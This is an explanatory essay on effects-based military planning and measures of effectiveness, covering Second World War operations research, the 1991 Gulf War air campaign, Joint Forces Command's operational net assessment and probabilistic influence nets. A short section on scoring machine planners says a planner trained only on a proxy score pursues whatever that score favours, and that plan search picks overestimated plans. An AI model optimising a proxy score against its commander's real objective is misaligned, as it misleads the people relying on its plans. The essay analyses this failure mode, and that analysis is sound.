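# Effects-based operations and measures of effectiveness: from military assessment doctrine to scoring machine planners

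## Tasks, effects and objectives, and how they are measured

Effects-based operations (EBO) was a method of military planning that started from the change a commander wanted in an enemy and worked back to the actions that would cause it. It grew out of the American-led air campaign against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters whose job included testing new ways of fighting, later tried to turn the idea into something close to a calculation, using models and databases of the enemy, but gave up in August 2008. American staffs still judge an operation by what it changed as well as by what their own forces did. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a short history written for the research organisation CNA, traces this practice to the scientists who advised commanders in the Second World War, though the effects-based approach made today's two main kinds of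 measure standard. Anyone who has to score plans produced by software now faces the same measurement problem.

### From end state to task

The end state is the set of conditions that a commander wants in place when the operation is over. An objective is a goal whose achievement brings the end state closer. An effect is a change in the behaviour or condition of the enemy, or of the surroundings, that the commander wants because it serves an objective. A task is an action that a commander orders a unit to carry out. Planning works from the end state to objectives, then effects, then tasks, and execution follows the reverse order. A commander can order only the task, and must then wait to see whether the effect follows.

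Suppose a country has occupied part of its neighbour and a coalition means to force it out. The end state is the neighbour in control of its own territory, with the invading army gone. One objective is for coalition aircraft to be able to fly over the invader's capital without heavy losses. The capital is defended by a network of radars that find aircraft, command posts that assign targets and missile batteries that fire. The effect the staff wants is to stop these parts from working together. Because the network runs on electricity from the national grid, the task at the bottom of the chain is to destroy the transformers at three substations on the first night.

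Each link in that chain is a claim about cause. The link from task to effect assumes that the bombs will wreck the transformers, that the grid cannot route power around three lost substations, and that the radars and command posts have no generators of their own. An engineer with good drawings could check most of this in advance. The link from effect to objective assumes that missile batteries without central direction can do little harm. That depends partly on the equipment and partly on the crews, who may fire on their own initiative, move, or save their missiles for later. The link from objective to end state assumes that a government unable to protect its capital from the air will give up land that its army still holds. This is a guess about what a few people will decide, and engineering drawings cannot settle it.

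McCormick (2010), a US Army major who had taught planning at the Army's staff college, treats such links as scientific hypotheses in *A Primer on Developing Measures of Effectiveness*. A plan tests them whether or not the planners wrote them down. His example is the "surge" of American troops into Baghdad, which rested on the hypotheses that more troops would reduce insurgent violence and that less violence would let Sunni and Shiite factions reconcile. The first could be true even if the second was false. Even the first is hard to establish, because violence might fall after the troops arrive for some other reason. McCormick thinks an analyst can reduce this uncertainty but never remove it.

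### What a staff can observe

An indicator is a piece of information, numerical or verbal, that is relevant to a task or an effect. Examples include a nightly count of radar emissions and an intelligence officer's written opinion that enemy crews no longer trust their orders.

A measure of performance (MOP) indicates how well a unit carried out an action. A measure of effectiveness (MOE) indicates change in the state of a system, which the staff finds by comparing observations over time. A single reading taken after the strike therefore cannot serve as an MOE unless somebody also recorded what the network did in the weeks before. McCormick draws a parallel with the evaluation of civilian public programmes, where an MOP corresponds to a programme's output (the services it delivered) and an MOE to its outcome (what changed as a result).

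Battle damage assessment is the estimate of what an attack did to a target physically and functionally. Physical damage may not match the loss of function. A substation that looks half intact may carry no current, and one that looks burnt out may be back in service within days. Even a good damage assessment doesn't prove that the operation is working, though people easily take it as proof. It covers only the target, and the commander wanted the target destroyed to achieve something else.

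For the strike on the substations, the reports might come in like this:

| What the staff learns | What kind of information it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve aircraft hit their assigned aim points | Measure of performance | Whether the hits did enough damage |
| The transformers have burnt and the substations carry no current | Battle damage assessment | Whether the air defences needed those substations |
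| Radar emissions are down by four-fifths on the week before | Measure of effectiveness, for the effect | Whether the radars lack power or their crews have switched them off to hide |
| Aircraft losses per hundred flights are down by half on the week before | Measure of effectiveness, for the objective | Whether the strike caused the fall, and whether it will last |

The measure in the third row is hard to interpret because a radar without electricity looks the same from outside as one whose crew is waiting without transmitting. The number improves in both cases, even though the network is still intact in the second.

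### When the task succeeds and the effect does not

The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), the current American manual on the subject for the Pentagon's five services, gives three reasons why a completed task does not show that an operation worked: the forces may have done the wrong task, they may have done the right task badly, or the enemy may have countered it. Of these problems, a measure of performance can detect only bad execution.

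Even if every bomb hits the substations, the strike can fail to keep the air defence network down for two reasons. If the network was already running on buried generators, the task was the wrong one, and radar emissions continue unchanged. If the network did depend on the grid, the task was sound but the enemy can counter it. The network shuts down for two nights, until lorries bring generators and the crews string field telephones between the batteries. The MOP is perfect in both cases. Only repeated observations of the enemy can distinguish them, because activity stays flat in the first case but dips and recovers in the second. The first case calls for a different target, and the second for another strike or an attack on the lorries.

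In Britain's air campaign against German submarines, crews could carry out their task exactly and still almost never sink a submarine, because the task itself was wrong. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, recounts how RAF Coastal Command set its aircraft's depth charges to explode at 100 feet. It chose that depth because a submarine had, on average, been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft attacked, and dived at two feet per second. The kill rate was 1 per cent. Submarines turned as soon as they were under water, so by the time they reached 100 feet they were well outside the charge's lethal radius of 25 feet. In 40 per cent of attacks, however, the submarine had noticed the aircraft late and was still at or near the surface, so the charge fell in the right place but exploded far too deep. After Coastal Command reset the charges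 to 25 feet and told crews not to attack submarines that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds, the kill rate rose sevenfold.

### Guns on merchant ships

A staff can also measure an effect correctly and still be using the wrong measure. The classic case comes from *Methods of operations research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook that first circulated as a classified document just after the Second World War.

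Early in the war, enemy aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British put anti-aircraft guns and gun crews aboard some of them. But the guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and a single gun with a barely trained crew had little chance of hitting an aeroplane. The argument over whether to continue lasted nearly a year. Analysts then found from the reports that the ships had shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. On that figure, the guns did not seem worth the price of installing them.

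The analysts later decided that the share of aircraft shot down, 4 per cent, was the wrong measure. The guns were there to protect the ship, and making a pilot miss protected it as much as shooting him down. So they compared what happened to ships that fired with what happened to those that had no gun or did not use it. For level bombing, Naval Gazing gives the chance of sinking as 25 per cent without defensive fire and 10 per cent with it, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Morse and Kimball judged that any factor above 2 more than justified the guns. In a hundred such attacks, the guns would save about fifteen ships and, if the general rate applied, shoot down about four aircraft.

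The number of aircraft shot down was the wrong measure here because it tracked progress towards wearing down the enemy's air force, and the guns had been put on cargo ships for a different objective. It is still a good measure of an effect on the enemy, and a fighter squadron has every reason to use it. The better measure is also open to dispute. Ships that did not fire may often have been taken by surprise, and a surprised ship is probably easier to hit whether or not it has a gun, so surprise may explain some of the gap between 25 and 10 per cent. The comparison also shows only that a gun helps a merchant ship, not what the same gun would have done elsewhere.

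In the book's next case, cost led to the opposite decision. The Allies fitted 590 merchant ships with nets, which hung from booms to stop torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another. Submarines carried the two types in a ratio of roughly 60 to 40, so the nets would stop 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent of the torpedoes that hit them. They covered three-quarters of the hull, which reduced the expected protection to 44 per cent. Analysts later received reports on 25 net-fitted ships that torpedoes had hit. Twelve did not have their nets out and ten did. From what happened to those ten, the analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, before any maintenance, so the analysts advised against fitting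 more. They needed both kinds of measure to judge the nets, because anyone counting only the ships fitted would have recorded 590 successes, and anyone counting only the ships lost would have held the nets responsible for sinkings in which nobody had lowered them.

The number of enemy losses sometimes falls because an operation is succeeding. German submarines were entering the Mediterranean through the Strait of Gibraltar by day, submerged where radar could not detect them. The Allies began patrolling the strait with aircraft carrying magnetic detectors. The patrol led to two sinkings in its first two months and another contact soon afterwards. Morse and Kimball report that no submarine then attempted the passage for more than six months. Measured by submarines sunk, the patrol would have scored zero during those months, even though it had closed the strait by leading the enemy to stop trying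 to get through.

### A number for a machine

A machine planner is software that generates or selects courses of action. It may search through possible moves, learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error in which actions that earn a higher reward become more likely), or be a language model that writes the plan. An outcome score is the number or grade used to rank the planner's plans or steer its training.

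Suppose such a planner has the merchant ships and a limited stock of guns. If it is scored on aircraft shot down, its best plan is to remove the guns from the ships. If it is scored on ships afloat, it will keep the guns there and also request nets for every ship. If the cost of the equipment is subtracted from that score, it will drop the nets. Each score is defensible on its face, but each favors a different plan. The British analysts had the chance to ask what the guns were for. A language model might raise the same point if somebody asked it, but a training procedure that rewards only the score does not encourage it to do so.

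A score close to the task is quick to collect and easy to credit to the plan, but it may have little to do with what the commander wanted. Scoring closer to the end state measures what the commander wanted, but the result arrives late, after many other causes have affected it. Designers of a simulation can score any level of the chain from task to end state because the program records everything, but the enemy's reaction is only as realistic as their model of the enemy.

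Effects-based operations grew from the example of the 1991 Gulf War air campaign. The Pentagon set up Joint Forces Command in 1999, and the command built its modelling method between then and 2006. Its commander, General James Mattis, dropped it in August 2008. The Pentagon closed the command in August 2011 to save money. In April 2026 the five services issued their current assessment manual, with a new appendix on measures of performance and measures of effectiveness.

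## The Air Force case for planning by effects

The officers who planned the 1991 air campaign worked from the industrial web theory, which American airmen began teaching in the 1930s. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained officers for its young air arm, believed that bombers could win a war by wrecking the few services on which the rest of an enemy's economy depended. The school never set the theory down in a single document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, reconstructs it from lecture notes and course texts.

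Major Muir Fairchild, who taught bombardment at the school, told his class in 1939 that a modern economy works only as long as each of its parts does. He pointed out that during the First World War, the mere effort of speeding up American industry had brought rising prices, shortages of food and fuel, congested transport and labour unrest. He expected bombing to do worse to an enemy. Another instructor had already predicted that the enemy public would eventually lose faith in its military and force the government to ask for peace. Some of the instructors thought bombing civilians directly was repugnant, and also wasteful because the effects didn't last. They preferred to attack electric power, railways, fuel and steel. In August 1941 four former instructors wrote the theory into the American plan for an air war against Germany.

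David Deptula, an Air Force officer, drew up the daily attack plans in the 1991 Gulf War and became the best-known advocate of planning by effects. In *Effects-Based Operations*, Deptula (2001) blames the disappointing results of bombing in the Second World War on execution. By his account, only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. A single target could take a thousand bombers, so commanders had to attack one industry at a time, spending seven months on ball bearings and aircraft factories, five on transport, and six on oil. Meanwhile, the Germans repaired the others. More accurate bombs would solve that problem, but they would not support the other half of the theory, that a people deprived of power and fuel will make its government give in.

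### Warden's five rings

Colonel John Warden ran Checkmate, a planning cell in the Pentagon, and in August 1990 he and his staff drafted the first plan for an air campaign against Iraq. He published the theory behind it as "The Enemy as a System" in 1995, and his chapter in *Battlefield of the Future* also explains it. He believes that every organisation made up of living things has the same five parts, which he draws as concentric rings.

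| Ring, from the centre outwards | In a body | In a state | In a drug cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, eyes and nerves | Government, with its communications and security | The leader, with his communications and security |
| Essentials | Food and oxygen | Energy, food and money | Coca and the means of processing it |
| Infrastructure | Blood vessels, bones and muscles | Roads, airfields and factories | Roads, air routes and sea lanes |
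| Population | Cells | People | Growers, processors and distributors |
| Fighting forces | White blood cells | Soldiers, police and firemen | Street soldiers |

Warden puts leadership at the centre because only the leader can agree to stop fighting. He therefore wants the whole war effort directed at the leader's decision, either directly or through the other rings. He puts the army on the outside because it shields the other rings, and he sees little sense in making its destruction the goal. Each ring also contains systems with five rings of their own. A planner who wants to know more about a country's electricity can map the power system the same way, find its control centre and its fuel, and keep dividing it into smaller systems until he knows enough to act.

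Warden considers two practical ways to make a leader comply. The attacker can make resistance bring greater losses than the leader will accept, or can paralyse him so that he cannot resist even if he wants to. Warden illustrates both with General George Patton's Third Army in September 1944. If Patton hears that his fuel deliveries will stop in two days, he will probably choose to halt in a position he can defend. If the fuel has already gone, he has to halt whether he chooses to or not.

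Warden disagrees here with the Tactical School, which had put the weak point of a state in the morale of its people. In the formula West quotes from him, the outcome is physical strength multiplied by morale. Warden thinks nobody can predict what bombing will do to morale, so he tries to bring physical strength close to zero, which would make the product nearly zero too. This avoids the hardest part of the old theory, because the planner has to know only whether the enemy's machinery still runs, not what the enemy will feel. But it works only if physical strength falls close to zero. If bombing halves a country's physical strength, the outcome again depends on how determined its people are, which Warden wanted to leave out.

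Warden relies on speed to get close to zero. He estimates that a state has a few hundred vital targets, with perhaps ten aim points each. If an attacker hits one or two targets a day, the defender can send every repair crew to the same place and move guns to wherever the next raid seems likely. If the attacker hits most of the targets at once, which Warden compares to death by a thousand cuts, the crews cannot keep up, and successfully defending one target saves only that target.

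Warden's account of Iraq shows why the two methods are hard to combine. He writes that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to grasp what the bombing was doing to his country, partly because the first strikes had disrupted communications so badly that damage reports had trouble getting through. Had Saddam understood, he might have asked for peace on the first morning. So an attacker who cuts a leader's communications to paralyse him also cuts off the news that ought to persuade him. Warden suggests that the attacker may have to give the enemy accurate figures for the enemy's losses, but few leaders would trust such figures from the people bombing them.

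Colonel Richard Szafranski, who debates Warden in the same collection, doubts that any of this was new. Commanders had long tried to attack everywhere at once, and the American plan for nuclear war had provided for it decades earlier. He also thinks the method suits smaller industrial states and is of little use against terrorists or insurgents. Warden replies that Iraq had spent heavily on protection and spare capacity and may have been the best-prepared country in the world. What worked there, he argues, will probably work elsewhere. His reply doesn't address Szafranski's doubt about other kinds of enemy, because Iraq, however well defended, had a national grid and one man in charge, and so was the kind of enemy Warden's rings describe best.

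### Control in place of destruction

Deptula begins with the purpose of war, which is to compel a political outcome. Destroying the opposing army has been the usual means, and many officers have come to treat it as the purpose. But forces that an enemy cannot use are worth no more to him than forces he has lost. Deptula uses the term "control" for the power to keep an enemy from using his forces effectively, which doesn't require stopping every enemy action. Iraqi pilots still took off during the 1991 war, but without a working air defence system to support them, their flights made almost no difference.

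Advocates also argue that planning by effects requires less force. An attacker who wants to disable the air defences around Baghdad could destroy every radar, command post and missile battery, but shutting down the power grid that feeds them takes much less force. He can use the remaining force to strike other systems at the same time, such as transport or the government's telephone network. As more systems fail together, the defender finds it harder to repair any of them or to substitute one for another. Eventually his leaders must either give in or lose still more control.

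As with the three substations, all of that depends on the defences having no generators of their own. The planners in 1991 did not rely on this. They bombed the power system and also sent aircraft directly against the centres that ran the air defences.

Deptula takes his terms for the timing of attacks from electrical wiring. Earlier air forces fought in series. They had to knock out the early-warning radars to reach the operations centres, then deal with the airfields and missile sites, before they could attack the targets they cared about. A failure at any step blocked the steps after it. In a parallel attack, aircraft attack all of these at once. Deptula gives three reasons why nobody had managed this on a large scale before. Bombs were so inaccurate that each target needed many of them, bombers needed many escorts to survive, and no commander had a plan built around effects. Guided bombs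 removed the first obstacle, and stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting, removed the second.

He is more careful than Warden about how much a planner can know. He writes that no intelligence service will ever fully understand an enemy's systems, and that the enemy may react in ways nobody foresaw. A parallel attack may therefore need repeating, and no one can say beforehand how long it will take. Warden thought that precision weapons had moved war "into the predictable", and that planners could forecast how many of them it would take to defeat a country. Precision lets planners predict that a bomb will hit a building, which is the task, but Warden wanted to forecast the end state.

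### The evidence of 1991

Both men keep returning to the first day of the war against Iraq as an example. Deptula's plan for the 24 hours beginning early on 17 January 1991 listed 152 separate targets, in addition to missile sites and the regular Iraqi army. It scheduled more than fifty of them for the first 90 minutes. By his count, the American Eighth Air Force attacked only 124 different targets between its first heavy-bomber raid in August 1942 and the end of 1943. The comparison slightly favors the 1991 campaign, since it sets planned targets against targets actually attacked. It is also a measure of performance, and Deptula complains that commanders judged older campaigns by such counts.

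Much of the improvement came from better equipment, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft, which would have been just as useful to a planner who cared only about destruction. In his 2021 lecture *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, Deptula compares two attacks from the opening hours. The coalition sent 41 aircraft against one airfield near Basra, of which eight carried bombs for three aim points. The rest jammed radars, attacked missile sites, acted as decoys or watched for Iraqi fighters. At about the same time, twenty F-117s flew against 38 aim points at 28 targets. The first attack used nearly fourteen aircraft per aim point and the second used about half an aircraft, a ratio of 26 to 1. Deptula gives 19, apparently because he counts aim points for one attack and targets for the other.

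A better test of the idea is an episode in which the aircraft and the bombs stayed the same and only the aim changed. The draft plan of August 1990 used all sixteen F-117s then available for planning against two underground centres that controlled Iraq's air defences. Weapons specialists had calculated that each centre would take sixteen 2,000-pound bombs, dropped one after another to dig down to the bunkers. Two weeks later Deptula learned from an intelligence report that Iraq had four such centres, each with three to five lesser ones that could take over its work. He did not have enough F-117s to destroy them all.

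Back in Riyadh, Deptula asked his colleagues to imagine a bomb of that size exploding at the far end of their building. They would probably survive, but none of them would stay at their desks. He reasoned that the Iraqi officers would surely leave too, and that emptying a bunker would serve as well as destroying it. He rewrote the plan with a single bomb for most of the centres and two for a few. (His 2001 account describes a less drastic cut, with up to two aircraft loads for each main centre.) By January the plan had 42 F-117 sorties making 76 target attacks, whereas before, sixteen sorties had gone to two targets. Each sortie now covered about fourteen times as many targets. Some of the added targets, such as storage sites, may never have needed sixteen bombs, so the change of aim doesn't explain the whole gain, though it still accounts for a good deal of it.

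The saving depended on a guess about how people behave under bombing, so Deptula had it checked. An officer from the Air Force's electronic intelligence command told him each day whether the centres were transmitting. If one was, an F-117 bombed it again that night.

### The quarrel with the damage assessors

Standard damage assessment would have misjudged these centres. A penetrating bomb leaves a small hole in the roof, and Deptula says that assessors working from pictures would have rated the building fully operational. He had the same dispute over electricity. On 15 February 1991, a month into the campaign, Central Command's intelligence staff reported that the attack on Iraq's power supply had not met its objective because not all 26 targets had suffered the required percentage of damage. Yet Baghdad had no power, and the grid elsewhere was not much better off. Deptula had already cut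 the strikes on electricity to the few needed to keep it that way.

He had wanted to stop the electricity supply in certain areas for a time, not to demolish every plant. Some Iraqi managers switched off their own power stations to avoid being bombed. This achieved the effect without risking aircrew, but an assessor counting wrecked turbines would have had to record each of those stations as a failure.

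Deptula seems to be right about electricity, and the case shows how a damage count can understate what an attack achieved. But his preferred evidence also has weaknesses. Managers who had switched off intact power stations out of fear could restart them once the fear passed, so the length of the blackout still depended partly on how many stations were intact. Silence from an air defence centre is as ambiguous as silence from a radar, since its staff may have switched to buried cable. And because the intelligence staff in Saudi Arabia did not report on whole systems, Deptula got his daily picture of them from a cell in Washington that Warden had set up. Warden, who had devised the theory, was therefore also supplying much of the evidence on whether it was working. It would be better to have independent evidence for effects that are harder to see than a blackout in the capital.

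Even the sympathetic accounts disagree about the effects on leadership and communications, which were harder to see. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), John Correll, a former editor of the magazine, writes that Iraq's command network had ceased to exist by the first morning. Warden says only that telephone service fell steeply and that air defence centres stopped controlling the units below them. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study for the Air Force led by the historian Eliot Cohen, had no Iraqi records to work from. Observers outside the country could see that the lights were out, but they had far less chance of finding out which orders still reached the army or what part the bombing played in Saddam's decisions. The survey's summary report concluded that it was probably too soon to announce a new era of warfare, and ended with the remark that "if a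 revolution is to occur someone will have to make it".

The length of the war is hard to reconcile with the claim that paralysis came on the first day. Bombing went on for more than five weeks before a ground offensive of about four days retook Kuwait. Deptula attributes the delay to mobile missile launchers, late damage reports, incomplete intelligence and bad weather, which left only 11 effective flying days out of the first 23. These are fair reasons for the slow campaign, but they don't explain why a government that had lost control of its forces kept refusing to give way.

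The coalition's air campaign also had five objectives, one of which was to make the Iraqi army in Kuwait collapse, and aircraft bombed that army throughout. Of roughly 220,000 bombs dropped in the war, little more than 9,000 were laser-guided. The army broke after weeks of bombing and then a ground attack, so nobody can say how much of the result came from striking the inner rings. Opinion within the Air Force was also unsettled. Bence (2000), in *Warden Vs Pape*, recalls that in 1997 the general in charge of the service's plans asked whether it should give up attacking strategic centres and concentrate on destroying armies in the field. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, goes further and argues that Warden's framework handicapped a generation of strategists, who hoped for a single decisive blow and neglected the long campaigns against an enemy's supplies and movement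 that have helped win wars.

The verdict affected weapons spending. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that a major Pentagon review cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf War when it recommended which weapons to buy.

### A way of thinking

After 1999 Joint Forces Command tried to turn planning by effects into a computed procedure, and in 2008 General Mattis rejected both the procedure and the idea behind it. Airmen replied that he was blaming them for the command's work. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, who wrote in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that the command had ruined a valuable concept by "promising unattainable predictability" and tying it to computer models. Deptula complained of a checklist with dozens of steps. Even Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine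 general who had led the opposition since the 1990s, conceded that Deptula and Warden had been right to make targeting officers think about systems, and that the command's version had done the most harm.

This defence works well for Deptula, who stated plainly in his 2001 essay that knowledge of an enemy is never complete. It works less well for Warden, who was promising predictability years before Joint Forces Command built its models. A staff that believed him might reasonably have looked for software to provide it.

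In 2013 the Air Force was about to gather its teaching on the effects-based approach into one doctrine document, which describes the approach as above all "a way of thinking" that requires no particular strategy. Deptula was still using that phrase in 2021. According to the document, a commander may even choose attrition or annihilation if that will produce the intended effect. This wording answers the charge that the approach is a rigid formula, but it also makes the approach very hard to fault, because if annihilation can count as effects-based, it is difficult to name a sensible plan that would not.

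Advocates of planning by effects have been quick to explain away its failures. They say bombing in the Second World War brought slow results because the technology was not ready. Afghanistan is the clearest example. Within a few months of the invasion in 2001, American and allied forces had driven out the Taliban and closed al-Qaeda's training camps. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Deptula's view that this was an effects-based operation, including the use of ground troops. He blames the long, unsuccessful war that followed on commanders who stopped planning that way. He may be right, but he was speaking in 2012, when everyone knew which part had gone well, and he does not point to anything written in 2001 or 2002 that would let a sceptic tell the two kinds of planning apart without looking at the results.

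Deptula's own work in 1990 and 1991, by contrast, could be tested. His first attack plan had a column headed "effects" that stated before the bombing what each strike was supposed to bring about, so anyone could check afterwards whether it had. If the air defence centres had gone back on the air night after night, the idea of one bomb per centre would have failed. The general advice to "think about effects" cannot be tested in that way, but the particular claims airmen have made under that heading can, and some have held up better than others.

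The 1991 war supported the claim that putting a centre out of action takes fewer bombs than destroying it, though most of the evidence comes from the man who made the claim. It also supported the claim that a commander learns more from the state of a whole power system than from the percentage of damage to each plant. Warden's larger claim was that a state paralysed at the centre is beaten even if its army is intact. The war did not test this cleanly, because the coalition never left Iraq's army intact. But Saddam lost his capital's electricity and much of its telephone service in January and still held Kuwait in late February.

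## Joint Forces Command's attempt to compute effects

The officers who planned the 1991 air campaign had to work out how Iraq's systems fitted together while drafting the attack. Joint Forces Command wanted future staffs to begin a war with that work already done. From about 2000 it designed a shared database for each likely enemy, which specialists would fill in peacetime. In a crisis, planners could look up an action and trace its expected effects, including unwanted ones, before anyone ordered it.

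The command called the process operational net assessment (ONA). U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004), a pamphlet for people who write military doctrine, describes how it was meant to work. The command had good reasons to try it. General William Kernan, who led the command in 2002, said that intelligence staffs had until then mostly compared the two sides' forces and studied the terrain. Other parts of government knew about the enemy's banks, ministries and broadcasters, but there was no routine for combining that knowledge. A staff that knows a hospital shares a power line with a radar station can look for a way to disable the radar without cutting the hospital's power.

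Supporters hoped ONA would provide more than better files. In *Effects-Based Operations: Enhancing Operational Art & Design in the 21st Century*, Admiral (2005), a US Army major, argues that commanders had always thought about physical effects but had lacked the tools to examine an adversary's behavior and how to change it. He expected ONA to help supply those tools.

The command's definition of effects-based operations shifted slightly. The February 2004 pamphlet defines them as actions that "change the state of a system to achieve directed policy aims", using diplomatic, informational, military and economic power together. Another definition from that year, which Admiral quotes, covers operations that a staff plans, executes, assesses and adapts "in order to influence or change" a system. Read literally, the first definition excludes operations that change nothing, so an effects-based operation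 could never fail, while the second allows for failure. Both require a "holistic understanding" of the enemy or the surroundings, which Deptula had said no intelligence service would ever fully have.

### The enemy as a database

Work began when a regional commander named a country or a possible crisis to study. Analysts then carried out a system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), which treats the adversary as a set of connected political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. They recorded nodes (people, places or physical things) and the links between them. A link could be physical, such as a cable, or behavioural, such as one official's influence over another.

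A second team listed the effects the commander might want, which the command insisted on wording as the enemy's behaviour. In the pamphlet's example, an ordinary plan would aim to keep the fictional Straits of Hondo open to shipping. In the effects-based version, the desired effect is that the enemy, Red, does not prevent shipping from passing. Analysts then look for whatever in Red's government or armed forces could lead it to close the straits. Planners could divide the effect into narrower ones, such as Red not attacking ships by air and Red not laying mines.

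Next the team looked for the nodes that bore on each effect, matched possible actions to each node, wrote down the likely side effects, and added the resources that each action would need. For the mines, the pamphlet suggests ports, airfields and the leaders of Red and of neutral countries as nodes. With invented details filled in, the entries might read as follows:

| Node | Action | Resource | Side effect to record |
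|---|---|---|---|
| Port where minelayers load | Bomb the mine stores | Strike aircraft | Dock workers lose their pay and blame the attacker |
| Military airfield | Crater the runway | Cruise missiles | Relief flights cannot land |
| Red's ruler | Threaten sanctions on oil exports | Treasury and embassy | Countries that buy the oil object |
| Neutral country's ruler | Ask him to warn Red that mines will hurt both countries' trade | Ambassador | He wants a favour in return |

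The staff used these entries to draw up courses of action and a ranked list of effects. It then issued an "effects tasking order", which an Army corps headquarters tried in 2002 in place of the traditional operations order. During the operation, the staff was to measure what had changed, correct the database and plan again.

The measures were the weak part of the example. According to the pamphlet, the narrower effects could also serve as measures of effectiveness. But "Red does not mine the straits" is true every day until Red starts mining. Like a silent radar, a mine-free strait is ambiguous, because Red may only be waiting for a convoy. The pamphlet raises the question of how a commander would know that Red had decided against mining but gives no method for answering it. It describes assessment as possibly the most challenging part of the approach.

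The command also acknowledged that one database could take up to a year to build and required specialist analysts and help from agencies that the Pentagon did not control. The work grows faster than the number of nodes because any pair of nodes might be linked, and a thousand nodes make nearly half a million pairs. The pamphlet describes the adversary as a complex adaptive system, meaning one whose parts change their behaviour in response to events. But an entry about Red's ruler describes him as analysts understood him when they wrote it, and updates would help only if the staff noticed that he had changed.

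### What happens when the links have probabilities

A database of this kind stores reasons for expecting an effect, but it doesn't calculate how likely the effect is. Researchers outside the command were developing influence nets to do this. An influence net is a diagram of true-or-false statements, with arrows running from causes to effects. Experts supply the probability of each statement given its causes, and software uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the commander's desired effect is, given the actions taken.

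The simplest influence net is a single chain. In an invented example, a neutral country closes its ports to Red's merchant ships. Red's exporters lose money, they complain to the trade minister, the minister takes the complaint to the ruler, the ruler forbids the navy to lay mines, and the navy obeys. If experts give each of these five links a probability of 0.8, the chance that the closure works is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

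The result also depends heavily on the experts' judgment. If the true figure for every link is 0.7, the result is 0.17, and if it is 0.9, the result is 0.59. Few people could defend 0.8 against 0.7 for the chance that a foreign minister will raise a complaint. Random errors partly cancel. If each link is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the result is typically off by about 0.09. But the same few experts usually supply all the figures, and someone who overrates the minister's courage may well overrate the exporters' too.

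Multiplying the figures assumes that the links are independent, meaning that each is as likely to hold whether or not the others do. Without that assumption, five links at 0.8 could give the plan any chance of success from 0 to 0.8. The chance is 0.8 if the links all depend on one fact, such as whether Red's ruler listens to businessmen at all, and so hold or fail together. It is 0 if each link fails in a different fifth of cases, because the five failures then cover every possibility.

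The multiplication also leaves out other causes, such as the ruler forbidding mining for reasons of his own. Suppose each step has a 0.8 chance of happening if the step before it happened, and a 0.2 chance if it did not. The chance of the final effect is then 0.54 with the ports closed, rather than 0.33, and 0.46 with them open. Closing the ports adds only eight percentage points, so a commander who sees no mines afterwards has little reason to credit the closure.

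Real effects have several causes, and an expert judging a statement with six causes would have to give a separate probability for each of the 64 combinations of true and false. A group at George Mason University that included Lee Wagenhals, Alexander Levis and Sajjad Haider used a shortcut called CAST logic, short for "causal strength". For each cause, the expert gives one number between −1 and 1 for how strongly its presence promotes or discourages the effect, and another for its absence. The expert also gives a baseline probability for the effect, so six causes require 13 numbers instead of 64.

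The software combines the promoting strengths into one figure, P, by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from 1: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), with another factor for each further cause. It combines the discouraging strengths into N in the same way. If P is larger than N, the net influence is S = (P − N)/(1 − N), and the probability rises from the baseline b to b + (1 − b)S. If N is larger, S = (N − P)/(1 − P), and the probability falls to b(1 − S).

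In the invented example, suppose the baseline chance that Red's ruler forbids mining is 0.3. Pressure from exporters promotes the ban with strength 0.6, and a public threat of invasion discourages it with strength 0.4, because he does not want to look weak. With the threat alone, the probability falls to 0.18. With both, S is 0.2/0.6, or one-third, and the probability is about 0.53. If there is a 50% chance that the exporters apply pressure, the software averages the two cases and gets 0.36. With more causes, it weights each combination by multiplying the causes' separate probabilities, which again assumes that the causes are independent.

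Timed influence nets add a delay to each link. If the ruler hears the threat on day 2 but the exporters' complaints reach him only on day 20, the probability starts at 0.3, drops to 0.18 for eighteen days and then rises to 0.53. A planner who looked only at the final figure would not see that the plan had made mining more likely for those eighteen days. The delays are also expert estimates, so the added detail depends on more numbers that are hard to check.

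Software that can score a plan can also search for better ones. Twenty possible actions, each taken or not, make just over a million combinations. If each action can also start on any of ten days, there are more than 10²⁰. The George Mason researchers therefore used evolutionary algorithms. The program generates a batch of random plans, scores each by the probability of the desired effect, keeps the better ones, then mixes and slightly alters them to make the next batch. After many rounds, it returns the highest-scoring sets of actions and timings it has found.

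A search like this selects plans with high estimated chances of success, including plans that rank highly only because the experts overestimated them. If twenty plans each have a true chance of success of 0.33, and the estimates typically miss by 0.09 in either direction, the highest estimate will average about 0.50, though that plan is no better than the rest. The gap between the highest estimate and the true chance is likely to grow as the software tries more plans.

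DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a larger attempt in the mid-2000s with a programme called COMPOEX (Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation). COMPOEX linked separate simulations of a country's politics, economy, society and other systems, so that the output of one fed the others, instead of using one diagram filled in by experts. Planners could simulate a campaign lasting months or years and look for side effects they had not anticipated. No one had to estimate the probability of a whole chain of events, but each simulation still depended on its builders' theory of how ministers, militias or shopkeepers respond, and an error in one passed into the rest.

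### Millennium Challenge 2002

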